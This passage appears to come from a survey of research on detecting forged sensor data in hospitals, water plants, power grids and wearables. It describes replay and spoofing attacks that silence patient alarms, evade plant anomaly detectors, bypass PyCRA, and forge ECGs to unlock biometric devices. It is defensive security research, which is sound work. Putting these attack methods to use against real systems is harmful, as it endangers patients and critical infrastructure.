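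Averaged over all attacks, the six general-purpose detectors had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.89 when the attacker altered both signals separately, 0.74 to 0.85 when the attacker altered them in step, and 0.72 to 0.83 when the attacker altered only the PPG. The gap between separate and in-step attacks comes mostly from replays and rate changes, which make up six of the 38 in-step attacks and have AUROCs near 0.5. Without them, the isolation forest averages about 0.90 for both kinds of attack, and the two averages also differ by less than 0.01 for the five neural networks. Altering two signals was easier to detect than altering one, but these detectors made little use of whether the two signals agreed.

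### Why the timing test failed

The timing test looks for exactly that agreement, yet it caught just 7.2% of PPG replays, hardly more than its false-alarm rate of 5.6%.

A two-second replay contains only two or three heartbeats at an ordinary pulse, and the other eight seconds are still in order. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins conclude that the timing of beats in intensive-care patients varies too much for such a short replay to stand out. The test's limits of 80 to 600 milliseconds are also wide. A pulse at a random moment would fall within them 61% of the time at 70 beats per minute and 87% of the time at 100 beats per minute.

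The AUROC against the originals was still only 0.55 when two better, published beat detectors replaced the benchmark's own.

Hospital monitors can add timing errors of their own. In *Artifacts in pulse transit time measurements using standard patient monitoring equipment*, Bennis, van Pul and colleagues (2019) fed a simulated heartbeat with a constant rate into one hospital's equipment. The measured delay between heartbeat and pulse rose gradually for about a minute, dropped by 31 to 36 milliseconds, then began to rise again. Swapping one signal-processing module for another changed the delay by up to 250 milliseconds. In *Unexpected sawtooth artifact in beat-to-beat pulse transit time*, Lin, Lo and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in recordings of surgical and intensive-care patients.

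If the benchmark's recordings contain this error, it probably explains only a small part of the failure. The delay would drift by about 4 to 6 milliseconds within a ten-second window, and the sudden drop would occur in only one window in six or seven. The shift between modules would be a bigger problem for a detector that compares the current delay with a stored baseline, because replacing a module could look like an attack.

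Changing the heart rate in both signals at once is even harder to detect with a timing test. Stretching both signals by 5% lengthens a 250-millisecond delay by 12.5 milliseconds, less than two samples at the benchmark's rate of 125 samples a second.

Timing tests may still work under other conditions. Cai and Venkatasubramanian's comparison of ECG with blood pressure worked well, but it used a separate detector for each patient, and the attacks replaced the whole window. The benchmark's test used one set of norms for everyone and had to detect two seconds of false data in ten.

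### Alarms that a replay can silence

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins also measured whether the attacks would change a monitor's alarms. They ran a simple alarm program on each window with and without the attack. The program sounds an alarm if there is no heartbeat for four seconds, or if the heart rate stays below 40 beats per minute for five consecutive beats or above 140 for 17. One version of the program uses only the ECG, and the other sounds an alarm only if the ECG and the PPG indicate the same problem.

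Requiring agreement is a common way to reduce false alarms. In the benchmark, it cut the share of ordinary windows that set off an alarm from 15% to 3.7%, but it also made the program miss more real emergencies. The share of true alarms detected fell from 88% with the ECG alone to 65% for a stopped heart, and from 82% to 20% for a very fast heartbeat. More sophisticated methods miss fewer real emergencies. According to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, the winners of the 2015 competition removed 88% of false alarms and 8% of true ones.

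The next table shows how often an attack silenced a justified alarm or created a new one.

| Attack | Silenced, ECG only | Silenced, both must agree | Created, ECG only | Created, both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of PPG | 0% | 38% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Replay of ECG | 36% | 26% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Replay of both, separately | 23% | 36% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Replay of both, in step | 32% | 48% | 6% | 0.7% |
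| Rate change of both, in step | 19% | 24% | 8% | 3% |
| Out-of-range values in ECG | 23% | 40% | 41% | 2% |
| Out-of-range values in both, in step | 23% | 28% | 40% | 37% |

The first row is the most troubling for a hospital. By replaying two seconds of PPG, an attacker silenced 38% of the alarms in the monitor that needs both signals to agree, even though the ECG still showed the emergency. The agreement rule prevents false alarms, but it also means that anyone who controls one signal can suppress real ones. The rule does protect against attackers who try to create alarms by altering only the ECG, but not against those who alter both signals.

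Two seconds can be enough because each alarm needs an unbroken pause or run of beats. A few normal heartbeats in the middle of a six-second pause leave no gap of four seconds. A small change in heart rate can also prevent an alarm. If the true rate is 150, stretching the signals by a factor of 1.1 lowers it to 136, just below the limit.

The detectors also missed most spikes, but the spikes did little harm. They silenced only 2% to 17% of alarms in the monitor that requires agreement, because one extra or missing beat rarely changes the result of a rule based on 5 or 17 beats.

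The percentages of alarms silenced in this monitor are based on only 47 windows in which the clean signals set off an alarm. Even if those windows were independent, the sampling error would be about 14 percentage points either way, so the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Each window also covers only a moment of an emergency. An attacker would have to keep up the attack for as long as the abnormal rhythm lasted, but could also replay far more than two seconds at a time. Replacing the whole window with a normal rhythm would probably silence almost every alarm.

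### Mistaking emergencies for attacks

Staff who receive an alert need to know whether to treat the patient, fix a sensor or investigate an attack. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins therefore trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on labelled examples of medical events, sensor faults and attacks. It achieved an F1 score of 0.97 for attacks but recognised only 2 of 92 windows from genuine medical events, classifying 71 as attacks and 19 as faults. A hospital that ignored every signal this classifier labelled an attack would miss most genuine medical events.

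The score of 0.97 is also only slightly higher than the score of about 0.94 that a classifier would get by labelling everything an attack. The test data was mostly attacks, with 6,392 attacked windows, 92 events and, judging from the reported proportions, roughly 660 faults.

The attacks were in windows from before the alarm, whereas the events came after it, so the classifier might have learned to tell early windows from late ones. To check this, Ugwuabonyi and Perkins also inserted attacks into windows from after the alarm. Attacks still scored 0.97, and the score for events stayed between 0 and 0.02. A shortage of training examples seems to be part of the problem. When they cut the training events into windows that started every second instead of every five seconds, the score for events rose from 0 to 0.22. That is still poor, but the extra windows came from the same patients, and adding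 more patients might help more.

### Network addresses that gave away the answer

Studies of another public dataset, WUSTL-EHMS-2020, have reported much better results. Its 16,318 samples combine body measurements, such as heart rate, with details of the network traffic that carried them. The samples come from a test network where an attacker's laptop intercepted some of the data, and 12.5% of them count as attacks.

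Ugwuabonyi and Perkins trained a random forest on all the columns, and it caught every attack without error. When they removed the network identifiers and connection flags, it caught only 49% of attacks. The most important column was the MAC address, a hardware address that identifies the sending device. According to the dataset's web page, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis (WUSTL) labeled a sample as an attack if it carried the MAC address of the attacker's laptop. A classifier that sees this address can therefore identify attacks without using the body measurements.

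A running packet counter revealed more, because all the data come from one session and the counter works as a clock. Samples from the same attack appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier can use the counter to learn when the attacks took place. Removing the counter as well reduced the share of attacks caught to 47%.

The labels cause another problem for studying false data. In some of the attacks, the laptop only eavesdropped on the traffic, so the body measurements in those samples are genuine and no test of the signal should flag them.

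Tarish, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-free evaluation of task-aware Nyström sampling for IoMT intrusion detection*, got a similar result with a different procedure, setting the test data aside before choosing columns or scaling values. Their random forest caught 47.9% of attacks but was still 93% accurate, because a classifier that never raises an alarm would already be right 87.5% of the time. XGBoost caught 76.6% of attacks, but only 57% of its alerts were correct.

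Tarish and colleagues list eight earlier studies of this dataset with accuracies from about 93% to 99.85%. None of them documents a comparable separation of training and test data. Their results may still be correct, and Ugwuabonyi and Perkins did not rerun them. But a near-perfect score on this dataset is poor evidence that a detector recognises false heart data unless the study shows that it left out the addresses.

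### How far the benchmark's results reach

The benchmark used fixed settings for all its detectors, and better settings might catch more replays. Four of the five neural networks received signals reduced to a tenth of their original resolution, which can blur the points where a replay begins and ends. Giving the LSTM autoencoder the full signal raised its score for replays from 0.088 to about 0.15, on a measure where chance is 0.065 and the best score in the main test was 0.110. But USAD, which received the full signal in the main test, had the lowest score of the six detectors.

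Ugwuabonyi and Perkins therefore describe the failure as a limitation of current general-purpose detectors, not of detection in principle. The theorem that replays evade residual tests does not rule out detecting these insertions, because it concerns replays that continue after any initial mismatch has faded. A two-second insertion has two joins, and a specialised detector might find them. But the evidence against using general-purpose detectors here is fairly strong. Six designs failed in much the same way on both ECG and PPG, and repeating the training five times made little difference.

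The attacks were all fixed in advance, which makes the high detection rates for crude attacks optimistic but does not weaken the results for replay.

The results may also overstate how well the detectors work, because the records do not identify patients and the same person could appear in both the training and the test data. All the signals come from the minutes around an alarm in intensive care, so the false-alarm rates are a poor guide to how the detectors would perform on a smartwatch or in an ordinary ward.

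The alarm program is a simplified stand-in for a commercial monitor, so the 38% and 48% figures do not predict what would happen in a hospital. The veto does not depend on those figures, because altering one signal can silence any monitor that sounds an alarm only when two signals agree, unless the monitor has another way to detect the disagreement.

The detectors are also limited because each examines only ten seconds of signal at a time and stores no earlier signal. Since the records do not identify patients, a replay of the same patient's signal must come from the same record, which lasts about five minutes. A receiver that stored that much signal could search it for the copy. The benchmark did not test this, so its results are not evidence against duplicate rejection. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins expect that detecting coordinated replays will require information from outside the ten-second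 window, such as earlier data, cryptographic authentication or network records.

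## Experiments with physical sensors: noise fingerprints and random probes

The benchmark's attacks edited stored recordings, so none had to get past a working sensor or fool a machine that would react. Other researchers have attacked real hardware, including water plants, robots and a hospital pump. Some of the defences they tested look for small errors specific to one device. Others send an unpredictable signal and check whether the measurements respond to it.

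### Where a noise fingerprint comes from

Two sensors of the same model never make exactly the same errors. *NoiSense* (Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa, 2017) explains why this is true of the sensors in water plants. An ultrasonic level sensor hangs above a tank, sends a pulse of sound and times the echo from the water. Its ceramic element also produces small random voltages. In an electromagnetic flow meter, water moving through a magnetic field creates a voltage between two electrodes, and the exact size and alignment of the parts affect the noise. Manufacturers can't fully control such details, and an attacker would find them hard to reproduce.

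A reading y is the true value x plus an error n. A program turns the errors into a fingerprint in four steps.

1. It estimates x and subtracts it. If no water enters or leaves a tank, the level is constant and any fluctuation in the readings is error.
2. It cuts the remainder into short stretches and computes features of each. NoiSense uses the mean, the standard deviation, the average deviation from the mean, skewness and kurtosis, plus the centre, the spread and the zero-frequency component of the spectrum.
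3. It trains a classifier on stretches labelled with the sensor that produced them. NoiSense uses a support vector machine, which looks for the boundaries that best separate the groups.
4. It checks whether each new stretch matches the sensor it claims to come from.

The zero-frequency component is the mean multiplied by the number of readings, so the eight features contain at most seven different pieces of information.

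### Forty-four sensors

Ahmed and colleagues tested 21 sensors in two research plants, one that treats about five gallons of water a minute and one that distributes water. They also tested 23 cheap ultrasonic sensors, most mounted over a half-filled glass. Every sensor gave one reading a second, and the classifier used 120 readings at a time, so each classification required two minutes of data. Using one minute of data instead lowered the accuracy on 20 of the cheap sensors from 96.4% to 95.6%.

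| Sensor type | Number | Correctly identified | By guessing | Errors per sensor per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic level sensor | 3 | 90% | 33% | 72 |
| Flow meter, treatment plant | 4 | 96% | 25% | 29 |
| Flow meter, distribution plant | 4 | 98.2% | 25% | 13 |
| Pressure transmitter | 8 | 92.5% | 13% | 54 |
| Radar level sensor | 2 | 99% | 50% | 7 |
| Cheap ultrasonic, 5 volts | 15 | 97.7% | 7% | 17 |
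| Cheap ultrasonic, 3.3 volts | 5 | 97.4% | 20% | 19 |
| Cheap sonar | 3 | 90% | 33% | 72 |

The last column assumes 720 verdicts a day. If every wrong identification set off an alarm, even the radar sensors would each cause seven false alarms a day. An operator would have to wait for several mismatches in a row, which lengthens the delay.

The 90% for the industrial level sensors may be the most informative figure in the table. Using data collected over six months, the researchers trained the classifier with each sensor on its own tank, then tested it with the sensors moved to other tanks. The fingerprint therefore came largely from the sensor, not the tank. For the flow meters and radar sensors, they used cross-validation on data from the same runs, which is an easier test.

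Accuracy stayed between 96% and 98% as the pool of cheap sensors grew from 5 to 20. But this kind of classifier can only label a device as one of the sensors it was trained on. If an attacker installs a new device, the classifier labels it as whichever known sensor it most resembles, which could be the one the attacker replaced. The table measures confusion among known sensors, so it doesn't show how often that would happen.

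Some of the separation also came from the mean. When Ahmed and colleagues compared ten cheap sensors by the variance of their noise, several overlapped, and adding the mean separated most of them. A constant offset can come from the sensor's electronics or from how the sensor sits over the glass. To check for the effect of placement, they removed sensors and put them back, and they show two whose spectral peaks returned in the same places.

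In another experiment, a sensor measured its distance from a wall while a second device sent it a false echo. After training on labelled examples of the same attack, the classifier recognised it in 99.3% to 100% of cases. The paper also offers a proof that such attacks are always detectable, because the attacker's signal adds energy and so changes the signal-to-noise ratio. This argument is weak because it doesn't show that the change is large enough to notice in the readings, and it fails if the false echo replaces the real one at the same strength.

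### Fingerprints in a running plant

When water flows through a tank, there is no constant level to subtract. Ahmed, Ochoa and colleagues, in *NoisePrint*, a follow-up from 2018, solved this by taking the fingerprint from a Kalman filter's prediction error, or residual:

r = C·e + η

where e is the filter's error in estimating the plant's state, C relates that state to the measurement, and η is the sensor's noise. Sloshing water and other disturbances affect e, so the fingerprint describes a particular sensor in a particular tank. The method identified sensors in the two plants with an accuracy of 90% to 96%.

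It also caught zero-alarm attacks, in which an attacker uses knowledge of the plant's equations and the detector to craft false data that keeps the residual below the alarm threshold. Staying below a threshold is easier than imitating the irregular fluctuations of real noise. However, the researchers assumed that the attacker could not learn the noise and add it to the false readings. *Noise matters* (2018), from the same line of work, includes stealthy attacks designed against the fingerprint itself. Its abstract in the research archive CPS-VO reports an identification accuracy of up to 98% on data from the treatment plant.

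An attacker who controls the connection between sensor and controller might not need to imitate the noise, because they can add a constant to the live readings and leave the real noise in place. A sudden offset would show up in the residual at first. But for a tank, the filter predicts the next level by adding the net inflow to its last estimate. Once that estimate includes the offset, the predictions are shifted by the same amount and the residual returns to normal. If the attacker introduces the offset slowly, even the initial change in the residual is small.

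### Cameras and copied fingerprints

The idea of sensor fingerprints came from photography. Ahmed and colleagues credit a 2006 method by Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan for working out which camera took a picture. Each pixel on a camera chip responds slightly more or less strongly to light than its neighbours. This pattern is called photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. A simple model of one pixel is

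y = x(1 + k) + n

where x is the light from the scene, k is the pixel's fixed deviation, and n is noise that differs in every picture. The method filters out the scene from many pictures and averages what is left. With N pictures, the random noise shrinks by a factor of √N and the fixed pattern remains. A new picture probably comes from the camera whose pattern correlates best with the picture's own noise. Later work applied this to fingerprint scanners, to notice when someone injects an image into a biometric check.

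But anyone who has enough of a person's photos can compute the same pattern and add it to a picture from another camera. Camera researchers proposed the triangle test to detect such forgeries. A pattern estimated from N photos also contains 1/N of the random noise in each one, so the forgery resembles each of those photos slightly more than two genuine pictures from the same camera resemble each other. The defender needs access to the photos the forger used, and the trace gets fainter as their number grows.

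The triangle test doesn't help against replayed video, because every frame of an old recording carries the right camera's noise pattern without anyone having copied it.

### A replay keeps its noise

The same is true of a water level or a heartbeat. If an attacker replays a sensor's earlier readings over the network, the noise in them has the same spread and spectrum as the live noise, because it came from the same sensor. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that NoiSense may miss replays, and *NoisePrint* excludes replays from its tests.

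When an attacker plays a recording to the front of the sensor, the sensor adds its noise a second time. If the playback reproduces the recorded noise faithfully, the noise variance doubles and the standard deviation rises by 41%, which a fingerprint detector should detect. The attacker can avoid most of that increase by smoothing the recording first.

To detect replays over the network, Ahmed and colleagues propose a physical challenge. A second ultrasonic device, perhaps on a buoy in the tank, detects the level sensor's pulses. At random times it sends back a false echo that is close enough to the true one not to disturb the plant. Readings taken during the challenge should contain the second device's noise, which will be missing from an old recording.

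An attacker who watches the live readings could try to imitate the change. According to Ahmed and colleagues, recognising a new noise pattern takes about a minute, so the imitation would start and end late. They argue for the scheme but don't report a trial of it. The scheme also wouldn't stop an attacker who adds an offset to the live data, because the altered readings would still contain the challenge's noise.

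### Switching off the sensor's own signal

Ultrasonic, radar and optical pulse sensors are active, meaning they send out the signal whose reflection they measure. An ECG electrode is passive and only receives. An active sensor can stop transmitting at a moment nobody else can predict. If the receiver still picks up a signal during the silence, someone else is transmitting.

Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) develop this method, called PyCRA, in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*. Their case studies used radio identification tags and magnetic sensors like those that measure wheel speed in cars. PyCRA can also include a confusion phase, a period of very weak signal that makes it harder for an attacker to recognise a challenge and respond in time.

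Random silences should also expose recordings, because an old recording contains the silences of another day. Suppose the sensor is silent in a tenth of its time slots, chosen at random. The recording agrees with the current pattern in any one slot with a probability of

0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82

and in all of 24 slots with a probability of 0.82²⁴, which is under 1%. The sensor measures nothing while it is silent, so more frequent challenges catch a replay sooner but leave the system blind more often.

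PyCRA relies on an attacker in front of the sensor being slow to react. In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) built PyCRA's check into a real drop counter, which uses infrared light to count the drops of fluid that a hospital pump delivers. They bypassed the check completely with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple parts. According to a course summary of the paper, the attacker's circuit could react to a silence in 2.8 microseconds, while PyCRA's original design takes one sample every 5 microseconds (200,000 a second), so the false signal could be gone before the next sample.

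Spoofing an infusion pump's drop sensor could have serious consequences for a patient. In a separate experiment without PyCRA, Park, Son and colleagues misled these sensors with infrared light. Over ten minutes, they could make a pump deliver either 3.33 times or 0.65 times the intended amount of fluid.

A defender could sample more than once every 2.8 microseconds, but a faster attacker would defeat that too, and the sensor's own light takes time to fade. Shin and colleagues concluded that no robust, general defence for active sensors existed at the time. The course summary lists two other options: shielding the sensor and the object it measures, or adding sensors of a different type.

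An attacker would have ample time to react to random probes of an optical pulse sensor. At 125 samples a second, samples are 8 milliseconds apart, nearly 3,000 times the attacker's reaction time in the pump experiment. Switching the sensor's lamp off at random could still expose an old recording inserted in the phone or the network. It would do little against someone who holds a fast light source to the sensor, and nothing against an artificial object that reflects the sensor's own light in a pulsing pattern.

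### Watermarks on a robot and a motor

A controller can add a secret watermark to the commands it sends a machine. In *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018) tried this on a Segway robot following a path. Their detector checked over a sliding window that the residuals had their normal variance and were uncorrelated with recent values of the watermark.

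The chi-square detector missed the attack, and so did two others that also use only the residuals but accumulate small deviations over time. They missed it because the attacker's false measurements produced residuals with the same distribution as those from genuine measurements. The watermark detector caught the attack, and the robot followed its path as well as before.

The same work also addresses the practical problem of setting the threshold. Engineers usually calculate the false-alarm rate as if successive residuals were independent, but simulations had shown that this produces consistent errors. Porter and colleagues therefore set the watermark detector's threshold empirically. They also estimated how far an attacker could push the robot's estimate of its own state without triggering an alarm. By this measure the watermark detector was only about as good as the others, but it detected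 attacks that the others could not detect at all.

The trial still depended on a model of the robot and a watermark that the attacker didn't know. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the need for a model in the case of machine tools, whose behaviour is often nonlinear and whose controllers are closed to outsiders. They fit a simulator to data from normal operation, and a reinforcement-learning program then learns in it, by trial and error, how strong the watermark should be. In use, the system keeps a running estimate of the probability of an attack, leaving the watermark weak while the estimate is low and strengthening it when the estimate rises.

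Aftabi and colleagues tested DynaMark on a digital emulator of a Siemens controller, a simulated mass on a spring, and a physical stepper motor. It detected replays faster than watermarks of fixed strength and disturbed the machines less. It also did better than a version that adjusted the strength without reinforcement learning. The researchers note that each process needs its own tuning and that the system cannot yet update its model during operation or recover the machine after an alarm.

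Adjusting the strength also creates a risk that suspicion will rise slowly if a replay begins while the watermark is weak. The earlier example with a variance of 0.1 showed that a weak watermark leaves little evidence of a replay. The designer has to set the minimum strength high enough that the first signs of a replay appear before the machine does damage.

### Recognising a wearable by its radio signal

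A heart sensor can't put a watermark on the heart, but its radio signal passes around the body. When a person walks, the signal strength between a chest sensor and a wristband rises and falls as the arm swings and the body gets in the way. A transmitter across the room produces a different pattern.

Yan, Hylamia and colleagues (2020), in *PHY-IDS*, used this to detect devices that impersonate a wearable. Two volunteers each walked for ten minutes in an office corridor wearing small radio devices on the arm, abdomen and ankle, and a hub on the wrist. One attacking device sat on nearby furniture, and another was on the wearer's own back. The receiver predicts the strength of each incoming message from earlier ones:

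x̂ᵢ = w₀ + w₁xᵢ₋₁ + … + wₙxᵢ₋ₙ

The weights w come from training on genuine traffic. With 10 values a second and a window of 10 seconds, n is 100. If the measured strength differs too much from the prediction, the system flags the message. Once it has 10 seconds of earlier traffic, it can check each message on arrival. For devices that transmit in bursts, it can check the first messages afterwards by predicting backwards.

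Accuracy was at least 99.8% against attackers who transmitted at constant power and knew nothing about the detector. Stealing the prediction model barely helped an attacker, because the model fits only the path between two particular devices. Accuracy fell to about 87% against attackers who had rehearsed on another person, and to about 81% against those who had seen the signal strengths used for training and learned how these related to what their own device received.

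These figures are closer to an upper limit than to expected performance, because Yan and colleagues simulated the stronger attackers from recorded data and chose the threshold that worked best against each attack. At ten messages a second, 81% accuracy means about two wrong decisions every second, and even 99.8% means one every 50 seconds.

*Securing On-Body IoT Devices By Exploiting Creeping Wave Propagation* (2018) describes SecureTag, a similar system with a wider trial. Creeping waves are radio waves that travel along the body's surface, and they differ measurably from waves that arrive through the air. When SecureTag detects a suspicious transmission, it starts a challenge and checks the response at the level of the radio signal. In tests with 12 volunteers, held in a laboratory, apartments, shopping malls and outdoors, the system stopped 96.1% of attack attempts and raised false alarms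 on 5.6% of genuine traffic.

Both systems check which device sent a message without examining the heartbeat in it. Like a digital signature, they can't detect a recording if the genuine sensor transmits it.

### From the testbed to daily use

Tests on working equipment can reveal problems that don't show up in a stored dataset. At the water-treatment plant, Ahmed and colleagues found that cutting a sensor's cable set off no alarm by default. When they swapped the level sensors of two tanks, both sensors kept sending live, accurate readings, but to the wrong controllers. One controller would have run a pump in an empty tank until the pump was damaged. A check for plausible values would have flagged little, whereas a fingerprint can show that the wrong sensor is reporting. The PyCRA pump experiment is another example, because PyCRA's weakness depends on the reaction times of two circuits,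 which no recording of normal operation contains.

Sensors still face milder conditions in a testbed than in ordinary use. The cheap sensors operated in a temperature-controlled room. Sound travels about 0.18% faster for each extra degree Celsius, so an uncorrected level sensor one metre above the water would be off by almost 2 centimetres after a 10-degree change. Ahmed and colleagues expect such environmental effects to be the same for all sensors, which would allow a program to cancel them out. That is plausible in one room but less so for a network of tanks, where some are in the sun and others in the shade.

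Skin contact would probably be a bigger problem for wearables. Sweat, movement and a new electrode can change the noise from hour to hour, and these changes may be larger than the differences between two chips.

Fingerprints also threaten privacy. Ahmed and colleagues mention research that recognises individual phones by the errors of their motion sensors, which would let an app track a user who has never logged in. Other researchers have tried to prevent this by calibrating the errors away or adding random noise, but that would also stop a health insurer from using the errors to check where exercise data came from.

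Wear can also change a sensor's fingerprint. The six-month trial is encouraging, but Ahmed and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier after every maintenance cycle and expect harsher sites, such as rivers and dams, to change the fingerprints. Each retraining needs data that the operator already trusts. If an attacker swaps a sensor shortly before maintenance, the classifier will learn to accept the substitute's noise as genuine. Legitimate and malicious replacements set off the same alarm, so a technician must be able to approve new sensors, and an attacker with the technician's access could do the same.

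## Studies in which the attacker adapts to the defence

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that researchers chose in advance. These tests measure average performance over a fixed list of attacks, but an informed attacker looks for the attack on the list that the detector handles worst, or for one that isn't on the list. Suppose a detector catches 99% of forgeries of each of nine kinds, but only 10% of a tenth kind. Its detection rate is 90% in a test that uses all ten equally often, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind gets through nine times out of ten.

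### What a fair test needs

The tester has to state what the attacker knows and then attack the whole system with every check on, because a forgery that passes an identity check is useless if the next check rejects it as a duplicate. The tester has to keep the threshold used in normal operation, and should also report the share of genuine data the system rejects, because a system can block most forgeries by rejecting nearly all data. The forgery must also still serve its purpose, so a false heart rate that looks normal but no longer hides the emergency counts as a failure.

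When an attack fails, the search for a good forgery may simply have been poor. Testers therefore need several methods of attack, and some sign that those methods succeed where a weakness exists. They also need to count attempts and compare the result with what an attacker achieves without trying. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, a study of brainwave logins from September 2026, calls this difference the attacker lift:

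lift = false-acceptance rate under attack − false-acceptance rate for other people's unmodified recordings

If a login already accepts 80% of strangers, an attack that succeeds 78% of the time has added nothing.

### Hiding a plant's faults behind simple numbers

Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested how little an attacker has to know to hide a fault in a water plant. Their attacker can listen to normal readings for a while and then overwrite the readings on their way to the detector, but does not know the plant's equations or the alarm threshold and gets no feedback. They tested three ways to fake the readings, all of which the attacker can prepare in advance: holding each sensor's reading at its average, sending random numbers with the sensor's usual mean and spread, and replaying old readings.

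The disguises break different kinds of consistency. Readings are spatially consistent if the sensors agree at a given moment, temporally consistent if each reading follows plausibly from earlier ones, and statistically consistent if they have their usual average and spread. A constant has the wrong spread, and random numbers jump around in ways a water level cannot. A replay of every sensor should be inconsistent only where it begins and ends.

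The table shows the share of anomalous readings that four published detectors caught, first without a disguise and then with each one.

| Detector | No disguise | Constant | Random numbers | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD, which learns the usual pattern of one sensor | 63% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Rules mined from 43 sensor readings and equipment states | 47% | 0.05% | 49%, or 5% after a change | 1.3% |
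| Predictor for one sensor | 28% | 0% | 31%, or 0.5% after a change | 0.5% |
| Support vector machine on three sensors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Constant readings are the most surprising case, because a human operator would notice if nothing in the plant changed. PASAD measures how far readings are from the centre of its training data, and a sensor stuck at its average stays close to that centre. The predictor forecasts each reading from the previous 20, and a constant is the easiest signal to forecast. Many of the mined rules apply only when something happens, such as a valve opening, so the detector stops checking them if the data show no events. Falsifying only four of the 43 values cut detection from 47% to about 1%.

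The support vector machine compared readings from three sensors at two moments 100 time steps apart. When Erba and Tippenhauer removed the second moment, a constant value always evaded detection. When they kept both moments but used only one sensor, every concealment method worked. The detector needed both the spatial and the temporal comparison, and even then it could not recognise a replay of all three sensors. It caught 96% of anomalous readings when the attacker replayed one sensor and 77% when they replayed two.

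Some of these results overstate the attacker's strength. The random numbers got past two of the detectors only after the researchers saw earlier attempts fail and adjusted the numbers, by reducing their spread or by reporting equipment states that no rule covered. An attacker without feedback would have had to guess those changes. The researchers also had to rebuild two of the detectors from their descriptions, and could not reproduce the published results of the rule-based one on its original data. The detector that did best had an easier task, a simulated plant with three sensors.

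Erba and Tippenhauer recommend adding disguised attacks to the public datasets used to test detectors. This would at least expose detectors that an attacker can fool by sending a constant value, but it would not make the test adaptive, because designers would soon train their detectors on the new examples.

### Old data in a power grid

A constant hides an attack much less well if the detector can see a neighbouring sensor that the attacker does not control. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in Transmission- and Distribution-level PMU Data*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied phasor measurement units, which measure the voltage and current in a power grid many times a second and timestamp each measurement using GPS. They used recordings from ten units in a high-voltage transmission network and seven in a network run by three universities.

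In one study, the attacker replaced the data from one unit with three increasingly careful fake signals. The first repeated the last genuine value. The second played the preceding seconds backwards, which gives a realistic spread of values but reverses the trend at the join. The third played the signal at half speed, so that it continued in the right direction. All three started without a jump and used only data from the attacked unit.

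The detector measured how closely changes in the same quantity matched between pairs of units over five seconds. The table gives the results of its neural-network version. The delay is the longest time the detector took to flag 30 measurements in a row.

| Disguise | Transmission network: caught | Longest delay | University network: caught | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value repeated | 99.8% | 0.7 s | 96.2% | 5.0 s |
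| Played backwards | 99.4% | 0.4 s | 94.4% | 2.6 s |
| Played at half speed | 98.7% | 1.1 s | 85.5% | 8.6 s |

The detector wrongly flagged at most 0.23% of genuine measurements. The percentages refer to individual measurements, not whole attacks, and at least some of the misses came at the start of an attack, when the five-second window still held mostly genuine data. The better disguises were harder to catch but had greater drawbacks for the attacker. Half-speed playback requires the attacker to keep recording after the deception has begun, and leaves them less time to do damage unobserved.

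These attackers still did not adapt, as none of the disguises used knowledge of the detector. The researchers also trained a separate detector for each disguise and tested it on that same disguise, with three minutes of data. Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to falsify all the data streams and keep them correlated. That would be difficult, but they did not test an attacker who reads a neighbouring unit and copies its fluctuations.

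### A wristband with no limit on attempts

An attacker trying to unlock a device can learn from each failed attempt. The Nymi Band's manufacturer had claimed there was "no known means of falsifying an ECG waveform" and presenting it to a recognition system. Eberz and colleagues disproved this by using recordings from the band itself to unlock it for 17 of 21 people. Two of the other four could not unlock the band with their own live heartbeat after enrolment either.

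The researchers did not know how the band recognised a heartbeat, so they sent trial signals directly to the recognition software in its phone app, at hundreds a minute, and noted which ones it accepted. These accept-or-reject answers alone showed which features of the signal mattered. Artificial heartbeats built from a person's enrolment data succeeded 75% of the time. Removing any one of the heartbeat's five waves cut the success rate to zero, and making the waves symmetrical cut it to 15%.

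They used what they had learned to convert recordings from other devices, training the conversion on data from people other than the victim. How well this worked depended on the source of the recording.

| Source of the recording | Unlocked with the original | Unlocked after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Medical monitor, arm to arm | 28% | 50% |
| Medical monitor, arm to leg | 6% | 6% |
| Monitor held in the palm | 0% | 24% |
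| Phone-based monitor | 29% | 33% |
| Any of these | 43% | 62% |

The conversion had a random element, and the researchers gave each converted recording two to four tries, counting one acceptance as success. Some of the improvement may come from the extra tries. The band set no limit on attempts, so trying again took only time, but a thief would also have needed the victim's wristband and phone.

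Eberz and colleagues discuss two defences, liveness detection and keeping ECG data secret. They expect liveness detection to become an arms race, as it has with fingerprint readers. They do not consider secrecy workable, because medical monitors and fitness devices also record ECG. The band's manufacturer had already stopped outside apps from recording raw ECG through it, but this only makes the best source of data harder to obtain.

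### Turning a pulse into an ECG

The attacker may not need an ECG of the victim. Krish, Paoletti and colleagues (2024), in *Biosignal Authentication Considered Harmful Today*, built BioForge, a generative model that turns one heart signal into another. To forge an ECG, the attacker needs some of the victim's pulse data, perhaps from a data leak or a video of the victim's face, in which the skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat. The model is trained on public recordings of other people, whose pulse and ECG don't have to be recorded at the same time.

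Krish and colleagues tested the forgeries on reconstructions of published login systems, using recordings from hospital patients and from people wearing consumer-style sensors. Four systems used ECG, two used pulse waves, and others used vibrations of the chest or the whole body. Many accepted a forgery more than half the time within ten attempts. Most of the ECG systems did so even when the forgery was made only from video. One login required both an ECG and a body-vibration signal. It accepted forgeries of both, made from one pulse recording, about 80% of the time within ten attempts.

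They chose ten because many systems, including Apple's phones, lock the user out permanently after ten failures. This makes the result relevant to real products, but it also makes it look stronger than it is. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

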